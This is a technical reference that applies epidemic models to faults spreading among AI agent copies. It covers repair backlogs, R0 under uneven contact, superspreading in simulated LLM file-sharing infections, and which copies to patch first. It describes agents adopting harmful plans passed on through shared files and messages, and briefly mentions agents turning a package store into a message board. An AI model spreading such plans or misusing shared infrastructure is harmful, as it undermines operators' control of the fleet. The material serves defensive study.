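Suppose that 1,000 inputs trigger a flaw, and that each round of testing tries one of them at random, including any that engineers have already fixed. If each repair covers only the input that testers found, the average number of rounds needed to fix all of them is

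N(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

With N = 1,000, fixing every input takes about 7,500 rounds on average, because the last few unfixed inputs seldom turn up. If the inputs fall into ten families of 100 and each repair covers a whole family, the same formula applies with N = 10, and the average is about 29 rounds. If a repair works on its family only half the time, the average doubles to about 59. (These figures are this reference's calculations from the paper's formula.) In practice, engineers cannot see where a family ends, but they can get some idea by testing each repair on reworded versions of the input that led to it.

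Majumdar and Chavan prove that repeated testing and repair will eventually cover any finite set of inputs if every unfixed input keeps some chance of turning up in tests, each repair works, and no later update undoes a repair. If the set keeps growing, for instance because a model accepts ever longer inputs, each input is still covered eventually, but there may never be a time when all of them are covered.

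Further training often breaks the last condition because it changes the weights that an earlier repair relied on. Majumdar and Chavan therefore suggest that engineers keep every past failure as a test and run all of them on each update. They would also include harmless inputs that the system must accept, since a filter that blocked everything would otherwise pass.

A single successful test is weak evidence that a patch works, because a model's output varies from run to run. To show with 95% confidence that a failure now happens less than 1% of the time, engineers need about 300 successful runs in a row for each case. This testing makes patches more reliable but delays them.

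An incomplete fix can fail to stop a contagious fault even if every copy has the fix. In the invented fleet, a filter that blocks a random 80% of transmissions lowers R0 to 1.2, as does halting 80% of the copies. The fault keeps spreading, but the number of affected copies now takes 35 days to double.

The result is worse if the filter reliably blocks some versions of the fault and always misses another. The missed version spreads among patched copies at the original 0.6 per day. If one affected copy in five has that version, and the filter also clears the other versions from the rest, the number of affected copies returns to its old level in just over three days. Such versions could arise by accident, since ideas changed as agents passed them on in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments.

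### When findings arrive faster than repairs

A patch also has to wait its turn. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models what happens when AI tools find security flaws faster than a company can repair them. Let a be the number of findings per week that need a repair, c the number that staff can repair, and B the backlog. As long as there is a backlog,

dB/dt = a − c

The arrival rate a is the product of the number of undiscovered flaws U, the rate λ (lambda) at which ordinary testing finds each one, the factor k by which AI speeds up discovery, and the share θ (theta) of findings that need a repair. The backlog therefore grows when k exceeds c/(θλU).

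A hypothetical company receives 20 such findings a week and can repair 30, so it can keep up with findings arriving up to 1.5 times as fast. If a new tool doubles the findings to 40, the backlog grows by ten a week. After a year, 520 flaws are waiting, and if staff handle them in order, a new one waits about 17 weeks for repair.

That calculation treats U as constant, but in Faghani's equations every discovery reduces U, while new code and configuration changes add to it. If flaws appear at a steady rate, U shrinks until testers find flaws only as fast as new ones appear, and the rate of discovery no longer depends on k. Faster searching therefore produces a permanently growing backlog only if new flaws appear faster than staff can repair them. Otherwise it produces a surge that ends once staff have repaired the old flaws.

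The surge can still overwhelm people. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites two bug-reporting schemes that closed because of the backlog, including one for the widely used data-transfer tool cURL.

Abbasi's data partly support the idea of a fixed repair capacity. Over four years, the number of cases linked to CISA's list rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million, and the number still open after 28 days rose from 31 million to 184 million. Abbasi concludes that the load has outgrown what manual repair can deliver. But the same figures imply that organisations closed about 38 million cases within 28 days at the start and 343 million at the end, so closures grew about ninefold while cases grew 7.7-fold. Repairs fell behind only in the last year, when cases grew by 78% and closures within 28 days by about 59%.

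In Faghani's model, besides delaying repairs, a backlog makes overloaded staff worse at choosing which flaws to repair first. It also gives attackers more time, because the dangerous period is the repair time minus the time they need to develop a working exploit. With Verizon's median repair time of 43 days and an invented exploit time of 30 days, that period lasts 13 days. If AI halves the exploit time to 15 days, the period lasts 28 days.

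Companies with a limited budget have to divide it between finding flaws and repairing them. Majumdar and Chavan compare these options in a game in which an attacker responds to the defender's spending. In one of their illustrative settings, a defender who can pay for both is compromised in 58% of cases, the same as one who can pay only for finding flaws. But the defender who pays for both is compromised for an average of 0.25 time units instead of 0.58, because repairs are faster.

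### Backlogs and cascades

Faghani connects the backlog to contagion by treating a company as a network of linked systems. Compromise passes along a link more easily if the link is strong and if the system at the other end has many unrepaired flaws. That system's susceptibility is

1 − e^(−ζB)

where ζ (zeta) sets how much each unrepaired flaw matters. At the simulation's main setting of 0.55, a system with one unrepaired flaw has a susceptibility of 0.42, and one with three has 0.81.

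Multiplying each link's strength by the susceptibility of the system at its far end gives a table much like a next-generation matrix. Let ρ (rho) be its largest eigenvalue, κ a factor for the overall speed of spread, and γ the rate at which staff isolate or clean compromised systems. A cascade can grow if κρ is greater than γ, so κρ/γ corresponds to R0. If every system goes from one unrepaired flaw to three, this ratio nearly doubles even though the links haven't changed. A network safely below the threshold can therefore cross it when repairs fall behind.

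Faghani simulated 260 systems over 70 time steps. The comparison of remedies assumed a scale-free network, in which a few hubs have very many links, and AI that found flaws eight times as fast as ordinary testing. One remedy doubled repair capacity, and another, segmentation, weakened every link by 60%. The table gives averages over 32 runs, with the compromised share weighted by each system's importance.

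| Remedy | Average backlog | Compromised share at the end | Steps until 20% compromised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubled repair capacity | 0.330 | 0.657 | 2.4 |
| Segmentation | 0.883 | 0.828 | 1.8 |
| Both | 0.343 | 0.623 | 2.4 |

Faghani stresses in the abstract that segmentation can limit the spread of compromise better than faster repair alone in networks dominated by hubs. In the results for this network, however, faster repair worked better than segmentation, leaving a risk of 0.657 rather than 0.828. Adding segmentation to faster repair lowered the risk only to 0.623. The cascade size was 0.838 without any remedy, 0.790 with segmentation and 0.587 with faster repair.

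The susceptibility formula suggests why. With the average backlogs in the table, faster repair gives a susceptibility of 0.17. Segmentation gives 0.38, but its weaker links reduce the effect of that susceptibility on spread to 0.15. The two remedies therefore slow the spread between systems by about the same amount, but only faster repair also reduces the chance that an attacker breaks into a system directly. This calculation, made for this reference, is rough because it uses averages, whereas the simulation tracked each system.

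The comparison depends on the size of each change, and both doubling repair capacity and cutting links by 60% are arbitrary choices. A company might find one much cheaper than the other. The simulation also does not test the cascade threshold, because Faghani's rule for updating each system includes no clean-up, so a system's probability of compromise can only rise. In every case in the table, a fifth of the network, weighted by importance, was compromised within the first three of the 70 steps. Faghani presents the results as a check on how the model behaves, and the inputs are synthetic.

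Faster repair has a further advantage for a centrally served AI model, because all copies share one backlog and a single repair shortens it for every copy. When owners run their own copies, each owner has to install the repair. Unlike repair, cutting links between copies also protects those whose owners never install it.

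## How uneven contact changes the time available

The patch deadlines above assume homogeneous mixing, but real copies differ widely in how many others they contact. A coordinating agent may exchange messages with hundreds of others in a day, while an assistant that drafts one person's letters may have no contacts. Highly connected copies make a fault spread faster than it would if every copy had the average number of contacts, and sparse links between groups slow it. The example fleets are invented, and the results for them are this reference's own calculations.

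### The next-generation matrix

Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz (1990), in *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0*, defined R0 for populations whose individuals differ. Their method first sorts copies into types, for example by model or by number of contacts. In the next-generation matrix K, the entry in row i and column j is the average number of type-i copies that one affected type-j copy passes the fault to while nearly all copies are susceptible.

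Wu and colleagues write the entries for agent sessions as

K = (λ/γ)q

Here λ is the rate at which an affected session of one type hands material to sessions of another, γ is that affected session's clean-up rate, and q is the chance that the recipient adopts the harmful plan. An affected session lasts 1/γ on average, so it makes an average of λ/γ handovers. A model that resists the fault has small numbers in its row, and a type that seldom sends anything has small numbers in its column.

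Multiplying K by a list of how many copies of each type are affected gives the next generation of cases. The first generations depend on where the fault started. After that the mix of types settles, and each generation is the size of the last one multiplied by the largest eigenvalue of K. Diekmann and colleagues define R0 as this eigenvalue, and the threshold for spread is still 1.

Suppose a fleet has 100 workers for every coordinating agent, and workers exchange messages only with coordinators, picked at random. An affected worker affects 0.3 coordinators on average, and an affected coordinator affects 30 workers. The fault passes from worker to coordinator and back, and each round trip multiplies the number of cases by 0.3 × 30 = 9. R0 is the factor for one step, √9 = 3, so the fault can spread even though the average copy affects only about 0.6 others. Diekmann and colleagues use the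 same reasoning for diseases that alternate between people and insects.

When R0 is below 1, the matrix also gives the expected size of a cascade. Wu and colleagues add up all the generations that follow from a starting list v:

v + Kv + K²v + … = (I − K)⁻¹v

where I is the identity matrix. The total over all types is the expected number of affected copies, including the first.

### One copy in ten with ten times the contacts

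In another fleet, 10% of copies make ten contacts each while they are affected, and the other 90% make one. Each contact has a 0.3 chance of passing the fault on. The average copy makes 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 contacts, so it passes the fault to an average of 0.57 others. If every copy made 1.9 contacts, the outbreak would die out.

If busy copies also receive ten times as many contacts as quiet ones, the fault is more likely to reach them. They make up 10% of the fleet but receive 1.0 of every 1.9 contacts, or 53%. A busy copy causes three new cases on average and a quiet copy causes 0.3, but either way 53% of the new cases are busy copies.

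| New cases | Caused by one busy copy | Caused by one quiet copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Busy copies | 1.58 | 0.16 |
| Quiet copies | 1.42 | 0.14 |

Because the new cases have the same mix whoever causes them, the largest eigenvalue is simply the sum of the diagonal, 1.58 + 0.14 = 1.72. The outbreak grows. The general formula for this kind of mixing is

R0 = chance per contact × (mean of the squared contacts / mean contacts)

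which here is 0.3 × 10.9/1.9. Diekmann and colleagues write the ratio as the mean plus the variance divided by the mean, so any variation in contacts raises R0.

If the fault starts in a randomly chosen copy, the first three generations average 0.57, 0.98 and 1.69 cases. An engineer who tested the fleet by planting the fault in random copies and counting only the copies they affected directly would measure 0.57 and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the fleet was safe.

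The R0 of 1.72 depends on the busiest copies both sending and receiving more messages than the rest. If the same 10% sent ten messages each but received 1.9 like everyone else, R0 would still be 0.57. A monitoring agent that reads everything but writes nothing cannot spread a fault, however many contacts it has.

R0 also depends on whether each copy always contacts the same partners. On a fixed network, a copy caught the fault from one of its partners, so one of its links leads back to a copy that already has it. The growth formula in *Velocity and hierarchical spread of epidemic outbreaks in scale-free networks* (Barthélemy, Barrat and colleagues, 2004) therefore subtracts one from the ratio, which makes R0 in the example 0.3 × 4.74 = 1.42.

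Suppose a warning in the standing instructions halves the chance that a contact passes on the fault, to 0.15, so that R0 falls to 0.86 and every outbreak eventually ends. Wu and colleagues' formula gives an expected cascade of about 12 copies if the fault starts in a busy copy, about two if it starts in a quiet one, and three on average if it starts in a random copy. Assuming every copy has average contact would give 1.4.

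### Fast through the busy copies, then slow

The invented fleet of 100,000 copies had β = 0.6 and γ = 0.1 per day. With the same ten-to-one split in contacts and β still averaging 0.6, its effective transmission rate during early growth is 1.81 per day, which is β times the mean of the squared contacts divided by the square of the mean. The growth rate r rises from 0.5 to 1.71 per day, and the doubling time falls from 1.4 days to about ten hours.

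The table shows how long the fault takes to reach a given share of the fleet, starting from one average copy, if staff patch each copy when they clean it.

| Share of the fleet reached | Even contact | Uneven contact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 13.5 days | 4.7 days |
| 10% | 18.3 days | 6.3 days |
| 50% | 22.9 days | 9.7 days |
| 90% | 28.2 days | 22.3 days |

When the fault has reached 10% of the uneven fleet, it has affected 46% of the busy copies but only 6% of the quiet ones. By the time it reaches 50% of the fleet, it has affected nearly all the busy copies and has to spread through quiet copies, which have little contact with others. Going from 50% to 90% then takes more than twice as long as in the even fleet. The fault eventually reaches 96% of copies, compared with 99.75% in the even fleet.

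Uneven contact leaves staff less time to patch a fault after the first report. With one report per 100 copy-days, the first report arrives in less than four days, compared with eight under even contact, but about 170 copies are affected by then instead of 51. A further two-day patch delay multiplies the number of affected copies by up to 30, compared with 2.7 under even contact.

New cases per day peak when the fault has reached about a fifth of the uneven fleet, compared with nearly half of the even one. If a patch went out on the peak day, operators would find it hard to tell whether new cases were falling because of the patch or because few busy copies were left for the fault to reach.

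Forecasts of the final size err in the other direction and come out too high. In the earlier example with R0 = 1.72, the formula for even contact predicts that the fault will reach 70% of copies. With the ten-to-one split, it reaches 19% of all copies (74% of the busy ones and 13% of the quiet ones). An operator who estimated R0 correctly from early growth but assumed even contact would overestimate the final size almost fourfold.

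Barthélemy and colleagues simulated this sequence on networks of 10,000 nodes with a few very well-connected hubs. The first nodes infected had many connections, and the average number of connections among newly infected nodes fell steadily until only the least connected were left. The researchers suggest that protective measures could change over time to follow this order.

There is some evidence of the same order among AI assistants. In 11 of the 12 large file-sharing runs in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants whose files had more readers caught the fault earlier. The schedule also gave those assistants earlier turns, which probably explains most of the pattern. Being well connected made little difference to whether an assistant eventually caught the fault. Among assistants with at least five turns, 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others did.

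### Groups with few links between them

Copies often work in groups, such as the assistants of two companies that occasionally exchange documents. Suppose the invented fleet has two groups of 50,000. The fault spreads at β = 0.6 per day within each group and at ε (epsilon) times that rate between groups, with ε = 0.001. The matrix gives R0 = (β/γ)(1 + ε) = 6.006, almost the same as before. The separation changes the timing of the spread but has little effect on whether the fault spreads at all.

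An outbreak in the first group grows as e^(rt), and each affected copy there affects εβ copies in the second group per day. By time t, the expected number of crossings is

(εβ/r)(e^(rt) − 1)

which reaches one after roughly

(1/r) ln(r/(εβ))

With r = 0.5 per day this is 2 × ln(833), or about 13 days. The date varies by chance, and in 90% of outbreaks the first crossing falls between day 7.5 and day 15.6. *Arrival Time Statistics in Global Disease Spread* (2007) derives arrival times in this way for two cities linked by travellers.

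In this fleet, the first report arrives after about eight days on average, which leaves about five days to patch the second group before the fault typically reaches it. A fault that spreads ten times as fast typically reaches the second group 32 hours after it starts.

Weakening the links between groups gains relatively little time, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the reduction in contact. In this example, halving cross-group contact adds 1.4 days, which is one doubling time, and cutting it to a tenth adds 4.6 days. Cutting the links completely prevents the fault from crossing.

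Some crossings fail because the first affected copy in the new group is reset before it passes the fault on. *Fluctuation effects in metapopulation models* (2010) accounts for this by multiplying the crossing rate by 1 − 1/R0. At R0 = 6, this correction adds less than half a day. It matters much more when R0 is close to 1, which is why faster resets are so effective here. The next table gives the typical time until a crossing takes hold, starting with 50 affected copies in the first group at detection.

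| Action at detection | Time until the fault takes hold in the second group |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6 days |
| Cut contact between the groups to a tenth | 11 days |
| Reset affected copies five times as fast (γ = 0.5) | 30 days |

Faster resets slow growth in the first group and also make each crossing more likely to fail.

Weak links between groups can sustain an outbreak that would die out within any single group. Diekmann and colleagues analyse individuals who mix mostly with their own kind. Suppose a fleet is split among thousands of small offices, and each affected copy affects on average 0.9 others in its own office and 0.15 in other offices. The fault affects about 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 copies in an office before it dies out there. Those ten copies together start 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 clusters in other offices, so the number of affected offices grows. Each office's staff would see a small outbreak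 that ended by itself, and only someone who could see all the offices would notice that the outbreaks were multiplying.

### Most affected copies infect no one

Even within one group, a few copies usually cause most of the spread. In the 12 large runs of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% of affected assistants infected no one, and the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of transmissions. Some of those that infected no one had caught the fault too late to pass it on. But among assistants affected in the first 30 steps, with about 20 steps left to run, 43% still infected no one and the top 20% caused 62%. The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each was the most widely read assistant in its run.

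Epidemiologists describe such unevenness with a dispersion parameter, k. They assume the number of new cases each infected individual causes follows a negative binomial distribution with mean R. A small k means most individuals infect nobody and a few infect many. *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (2005) points out that R0 alone can hide this variation, as the SARS outbreak showed. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites estimates of k between roughly 0.1 and 0.6 for SARS and COVID-19.

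The parameter changes the chance x that an outbreak starting from one copy dies out by itself. All the outbreaks started by that copy's direct cases must also die out, and *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* gives the resulting equation. In the notation used here it is

x = (1 + (R/k)(1 − x))^(−k)

and the answer is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. The table applies it to the file-sharing runs, with R measured among assistants affected in the first 15 steps.

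| Model | R | k | Chance that an outbreak from one assistant dies out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | over 1,000 | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 1.18 | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.62 | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.37 | 68% |
| All four | 1.66 | 0.79 | 64% |

Kimi-K2.6 had the highest R, but its outbreaks are more likely to die out than Luna's because a few assistants caused so much of its spread. No Luna assistant infected more than three others.

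If every assistant were expected to cause the same number of new cases, the pooled chance of extinction would be 33% rather than 64%. The simple compartment models give 1/R, or 60%, because some copies in them stay affected much longer than others. A k of 0.79 therefore means that spread is only slightly more uneven than those models assume.

All 12 runs produced outbreaks. Each run began with three planted files. If each file had a 64% chance of failing to start an outbreak, about a quarter of runs would have died out, and the chance of all 12 producing outbreaks would be about 3%. The formula probably overstates extinction in these simulations, because an affected file that one assistant resisted could still affect a later reader. The estimates of R and k are also rough, since each comes from three runs.

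The effect is large at lower values of k. If the invented fleet had R0 = 6 and k = 0.1, 76% of outbreaks would die out, compared with one in six in the simple model. Average outbreak size, counting those that die out, still grows at the same rate, so the surviving 24% must be larger to compensate. They are about four times the size that the growth formula gives, equivalent to a head start of nearly three days.

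A fault that dies out in a trial may therefore still be dangerous. With these values, three trial releases, each from a single copy, would all die out 44% of the time. A fourth could then spread faster than forecasts based on the average would predict.

### Networks with no threshold

The ratio of the mean squared number of contacts to the mean number can become very large if a few copies have very many contacts. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with c contacts falls roughly as c^(−γ). When γ is between 2 and 3, the mean number of contacts is finite, but the mean square grows without limit as the network grows.

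Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, worked out what this means for a fault that can affect cleaned nodes again. Let a be the rate at which the fault crosses one link, divided by the clean-up rate. It persists if a exceeds

mean connections / mean of the squared connections

In an infinitely large scale-free network this threshold is zero, so no clean-up rate is high enough to eliminate the fault.

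The fault may persist at a very low level, though. In the simulated scale-free networks, where every node had at least three connections and the average was six, the affected share settles at about 2e^(−1/(3a)). This leaves 7% of nodes affected when a = 0.1 and three in 100,000 when a = 0.03. If every node had exactly six connections, the fault would die out whenever a was below 0.17.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani thought uneven contact explained a puzzle in the records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Strains affected only a tiny fraction of machines, yet they typically survived for six to 14 months, even though antivirus software usually recognised them within days or weeks. In an evenly connected network, a virus would behave like that only if its spreading rate happened to lie just above the threshold. Slow installation of antivirus updates could also have kept old strains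 alive, and the two researchers themselves link the long lifetimes to how people adopted protective measures.

Real networks are finite, which limits the largest hub and restores a threshold. For an exponent of 2.5, *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2002) calculates that the threshold in a network of N nodes is about 3/N^(1/3) times that of an even network with the same average number of connections. That is 14% at 10,000 nodes and 6% at 100,000. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) notes that simple models that assume even contact can overestimate the threshold by a factor of ten or more.

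Capping the number of connections per hub has a similar effect. In a network of 100,000 copies with that exponent and at least one connection each, the largest hub would have about 2,150 connections. If the software limited each copy to 100, the threshold would be 4.6 times as high.

These results also assume that a hub uses each of its links as often as an ordinary node does. A web server can do that, but an agent that can handle only 50 messages a day cannot, even if 2,000 others have its address. The number of messages an agent exchanges is therefore a better measure of its contact than the length of its contact list.

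### Shared files, registries and coordinators

A shared file is a hub even if no agent has unusually many contacts. If 500 assistants read the same page of instructions, one bad edit can reach all of them. A software registry from which many agents install packages works the same way, and so did the package store that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board.

Coordinating agents are hubs too, but in a small team a fault can stop spreading once it has passed through the hub. Suppose the 100 workers in the earlier example always report to the same coordinator. If one worker is affected, there is a 70% chance that the fault stops there. Otherwise it reaches the coordinator, which passes it to about 30 of the other workers. It then stops, because the workers' only contact is the coordinator, which is already affected. The average is about ten affected agents, but the actual number is almost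 always either one or close to 32.

Hubs do not always determine how far a fault spreads. In the 36 smaller groups of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the density of the sharing network, the number of readers per file and several other measures of structure had almost no correlation with the share of assistants affected. The researchers built every group so that the fault could reach every assistant, and groups of at most 12 left little room for a hub to have far more connections than the others.

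The best-measured network of real agents is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) covers 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments over 30 days from 28 January 2026. Connections were spread very unevenly across agents. Power-law fits gave exponents from 1.95 to 2.83, although a pure power law describes the data poorly. The top 1% of agents accounted for 29% of engagement.

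As a rough estimate from those last figures, if the top 1% of agents both sent and received 29% of all contacts and the rest had equal numbers of contacts, the mean of the squared contacts would be about nine times the square of the mean. R0 would then be about nine times the value calculated from the average number of contacts.

The agents that start the most interactions are probably not the ones that receive the most attention. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) finds that a small group of agents starts an exceptionally large number of interactions, and that attention is concentrated on a limited set of recipients. If the two groups are mostly different agents, the factor is well below nine. An agent also has to read a post before it replies, so a fault can travel from the author to the commenter as well as the other way. Neither dataset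 can be used to count the agents that read a post without interacting with it.

The hubs may not last either. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) studied Moltbook from its launch to 8 February and found no stable central agents in the daily networks. If the busiest agents change every day and a fault takes several days to pass on, an affected agent's contacts average out, and growth is closer to the even model. The study counted about 1.84 million comments, 18 times as many as *MoltGraph* recorded over a longer period. *MoltGraph* therefore probably covers only a small part of the activity, and its measure of unevenness could change with fuller data.

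Moltbook's ranking system may add to the unevenness. Mukherjee and colleagues compared posts on which several agents had acted almost simultaneously with similar posts that had no such burst. The posts with bursts had 243% higher exposure in later snapshots of the site's feeds. This does not prove that the bursts caused the extra exposure, since a good post could attract both. But if they did, a fault that led agents to comment on the same post would reach more agents as a result, and its transmission rate would rise during the outbreak.

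Public social networks are a poor guide to the office assistants and coding agents that most companies run. Researchers have mapped possible links between those agents but not how often the agents use them. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents. In some, runs that were meant to be separate shared a network, a workspace or the accounts of a web application. In others, each run had its own network or none. An object that survives between runs can link agents that never operate at the same time. A link becomes a contact only when a second agent takes in what the first left there, and the set-ups did not record how often that happens.

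## Which copies to patch first when fixes are scarce or late

When some copies have more contact than others, operators have less time, but a few fixes can do a lot if they go to the right copies. Fixes are scarce when each one takes an engineer's time, or when a server can deliver only a limited number a day. The fleets in this section are invented, and their results are this reference's own calculations.

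### The busiest tenth

The earlier two-type fleet, in which 10% of copies have ten times as many contacts as the rest, had an R0 of 1.72. Let R be the same average after some copies are patched, and suppose that contacts with a patched copy fail to spread the fault. If operators patch all the busy copies, the fault can spread only between quiet copies, and R falls to 0.14. If they patch a random 10% of copies instead, R falls only to 1.55.

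With random patching, R drops below 1 once 42% of the fleet has the fix. Operators who know which copies are busy need to patch only 46% of them, or 4.6% of the fleet. Patching every quiet copy and no busy ones would use twenty times as many fixes and leave R at 1.58, so the outbreak would still grow.

*EpidemIQs* (2025), which describes a team of AI agents that writes papers on epidemic modelling, has a similar example with 10,000 nodes, of which 1,000 have ten connections and the rest have one or three. The agents calculated that vaccination would have to cover 75% of nodes if they were chosen at random, or 11.25% if the best connected came first. The second figure looks slightly low, since the formula for fixed networks in the previous section gives a threshold nearer 14%, but that is still less than a fifth of the threshold for random vaccination.

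The operator's list of busy copies can be inaccurate, but it has to rank copies by the right kind of activity. In the two-type fleet, patching 10% of copies brings R below 1 as long as those include at least 45% of the busy ones. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) tested how well Moltbook holds together when accounts disappear. Removing a random 1% of accounts left the largest connected part at 99% of its size, and removing the 1% that received the most interactions left it at 98%. Removing the 1% that started the most interactions cut it to 75%. This measures whether paths between agents exist, not how fast a fault would travel along them, but it suggests that ranking agents by popularity could lead an operator to patch the wrong ones.

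### When the busy copies already have the fault

Busy copies catch a fault early, so many of them may already be affected when a late fix arrives. The table uses the larger uneven fleet, which has 100,000 copies, an average β of 0.6 per day, γ of 0.1 and R0 of 18. Operators have 10,000 fixes, which take effect all at once, and they patch any other copy only when they clean it. The table gives the share of the fleet that the fault ever reaches, which is 96% without the 10,000 fixes.

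| Share reached when the fixes take effect | Busiest 10%, fix protects but does not clean | Busiest 10%, fix also cleans | Random 10%, fix protects but does not clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52% | 52% | 85% |
| 1% | 60% | 53% | 85% |
| 10% | 83% | 62% | 86% |

Patching the busiest copies early does not end this outbreak, because R is still 1.5 among the quiet ones. But it lengthens the doubling time from ten hours to two weeks, which gives operators time to patch the rest.

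By the time the fault has reached 10% of the fleet, it has affected 46% of the busy copies. A fix that only protects unaffected copies cannot help the busy copies already affected, and each of those affects about 15 quiet copies before it is reset. Patching busy copies first then works hardly better than patching at random. The fault spreads from 1% to 10% of this fleet in only 1.6 days.

Cleaning busy copies without patching them gains very little. With 10% of the fleet reached, a busy copy that staff had reset would catch the fault again after little more than a day on average, and a quiet copy after about 12 days.

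### A cut-off time for each group

When patching has a cost of its own, operators also have to decide how long to continue in each part of the fleet. Eshghi, Khouzani and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Patching in Clustered Malware Epidemics*, worked this out for mobile devices in groups, such as the phones in different districts of a city. Group j affects group i at its own rate β_ji. Some devices in each group, the dispatchers, have the fix from the start and deliver it to others. Let D_j be the share of group j that are dispatchers, b_ji the rate at which they contact group i, and u_j their effort, from 0 (no patching) to 1 (full speed). Then

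dS_i/dt = −S_i Σ β_ji I_j − S_i Σ b_ji D_j u_j

dI_i/dt = S_i Σ β_ji I_j − πI_i Σ b_ji D_j u_j

where Σ adds over all groups j. The number π describes how well the fix works on a device that already has the fault. At π = 0 it only protects susceptible devices, and at π = 1 it cleans affected ones equally well. In a second version of the model, recipients pass the fix on, so the share of dispatchers grows as the rollout proceeds.

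The manager chooses the efforts to minimise a total cost over a period from 0 to T:

∫ [f(I) − L(R) + Σ D_i h_i(u_i)] dt

Here f(I) is the damage that affected devices do, L(R) is the benefit of knowing that patched devices are safe, and h_i(u_i) is the resources, such as bandwidth or battery life, that each dispatcher in group i uses for patching.

Eshghi and colleagues proved that the best plan has a simple form. If h_i is concave, so that each increase in effort adds no more to h_i than the last, group i's dispatchers work at full speed until a cut-off time t_i and then stop. If h_i is strictly convex, so that each increase adds more than the last, they work at full speed, then slow down smoothly until they stop. The full-speed phase can have zero length, so a group may never start if patching is not worth the effort.

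The proof depends on a quantity φ_i(t), the future cost that one more unit of effort by group i's dispatchers would avoid at time t. Eshghi and colleagues show that it always falls and reaches zero at T. At each moment the best effort is the value of u that makes

h_i(u) − φ_i(t)u

as small as possible. If h_i is concave, the minimum is always at one end of the range, so the choice is all or nothing, and dispatchers stop when φ_i(t) drops below h_i(1). If h_i is convex, the minimum can lie in between, and it moves down as φ_i falls. The form of the plan in each group depends only on that group's own patching cost, while the cut-off times depend on the whole network and on where the fault began.

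In this model, no group benefits from delayed patching, so the operator starts patching every group immediately and decides which to stop patching first. This is partly because each group has its own dispatchers and its own speed limit. The theorem does not solve the problem of dividing a single pool of 10,000 fixes, where each fix given to one group is unavailable to the others.

### Lines, stars and complete networks

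In the numerical examples, regions connect in different layouts, the fault starts in one region, and 20% of each region's devices act as dispatchers. In a line of ten regions, if the fix cleans faulty devices as well as protecting susceptible ones, patching is worth continuing longest near the source and for less time in regions farther away. If the fix only protects, patching lasts longest in a middle region, because regions near the source soon have few susceptible devices left and the fault hardly reaches the far end within the period.

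In a star network, a central region connects to every outer one, and the fault starts in an outer region with 60% of its devices affected. If the fix only protects susceptible devices, dispatchers stop patching the centre first, despite its connections, because the fault quickly leaves few susceptible devices there. If the fix also cleans affected devices, they patch the centre longest, because an affected device there can spread the fault to every region.

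Eshghi and colleagues compared the costs of patching plans for two to five regions connected in a line. With five regions, the best plan with constant patching rates cost about 40% more than the optimal one, and a plan calculated as if all devices mixed evenly cost about twice as much. In networks of up to 11 regions where every region connects to every other, letting recipients pass the fix on was up to 60% more efficient than relying on fixed dispatchers. Letting recipients pass it on also increases the risk that someone tampers with the fix on the way.

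The model starts when the manager has detected the fault and already has the fix, so the patch delay τ changes only the number of devices affected at the start. In the star, a longer delay means that more of the centre is already lost, so if the fix only protects, patching there should be even less worthwhile. The cut-off times also depend on T. The model leaves out damage after T, so its solution can be to abandon a distant region that the fault would have reached a week after T.

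### Patching ahead of the fault

A fix may also take time to work after someone applies it, for instance because an owner has to restart an agent and replace its passwords. In *Effective Delayed Patching for Transient Malware Control on Networks*, Vuong, Lee and Eun (2025) assume that every fix takes a time T to work. A copy that catches the fault in the meantime stays affected, and its fix is wasted.

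Suppose that ten copies stand in a line beyond one affected copy, the fault crosses each link at a rate of 0.5 per day, and the only available fix takes four days to work. If the operator patches the nearest copy, the fault has an 86% chance of getting there first, and the fix saves only 1.4 of the ten copies on average. Patching the fourth copy saves 6.0 on average, because the fault has only a 14% chance of reaching it within four days. Patching further out saves fewer, because more of the copies in front of the patched one are lost. If the fix worked immediately, patching the nearest copy would be best and would save all ten.

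On a real network the fault can take many routes, so Vuong and colleagues first estimate the chance that it has reached each copy by time T. For a copy i that is healthy at the start, they calculate

y_i = Σ n_m(i) (βT)^m / m!

where β is the rate of spread across one link and n_m(i) is the number of routes of m steps from the copies first affected to copy i, not counting routes that pass through another of those first copies. The chance that copy i is affected by T is then at most 1 − e^(−y_i). An older and simpler bound grows exponentially and soon exceeds 1, which no probability can do.

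The newer bound can still be far too high, because it counts routes that double back. For the fourth copy in the line it gives 68%, compared with the true 14%. This has little effect on the decision here, because the bound crosses 50% between the fourth and fifth copies, and patching the fifth saves 5.7 copies, nearly as many as the best choice.

The next step is to find the boundary between the copies that the fault will probably have reached and those that it will not. Write p_i for the estimated chance for copy i. Each link between copies i and j gets the weight

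p_i(1 − p_j) + p_j(1 − p_i)

which is roughly the chance that exactly one end is affected at time T. The weight is 0.82 for a link between copies at 90% and 10%, and 0.10 for a link between two copies at 95%. An algorithm then divides the network in two along the links with high weights. It uses a standard method, the normalised cut, which avoids slicing off tiny groups. To keep the cut in a sensible place, Vuong and colleagues fix the sides of up to 10% of the copies in advance. The first affected copies and their neighbours go on one side, and the healthy copies furthest from them go on the other.

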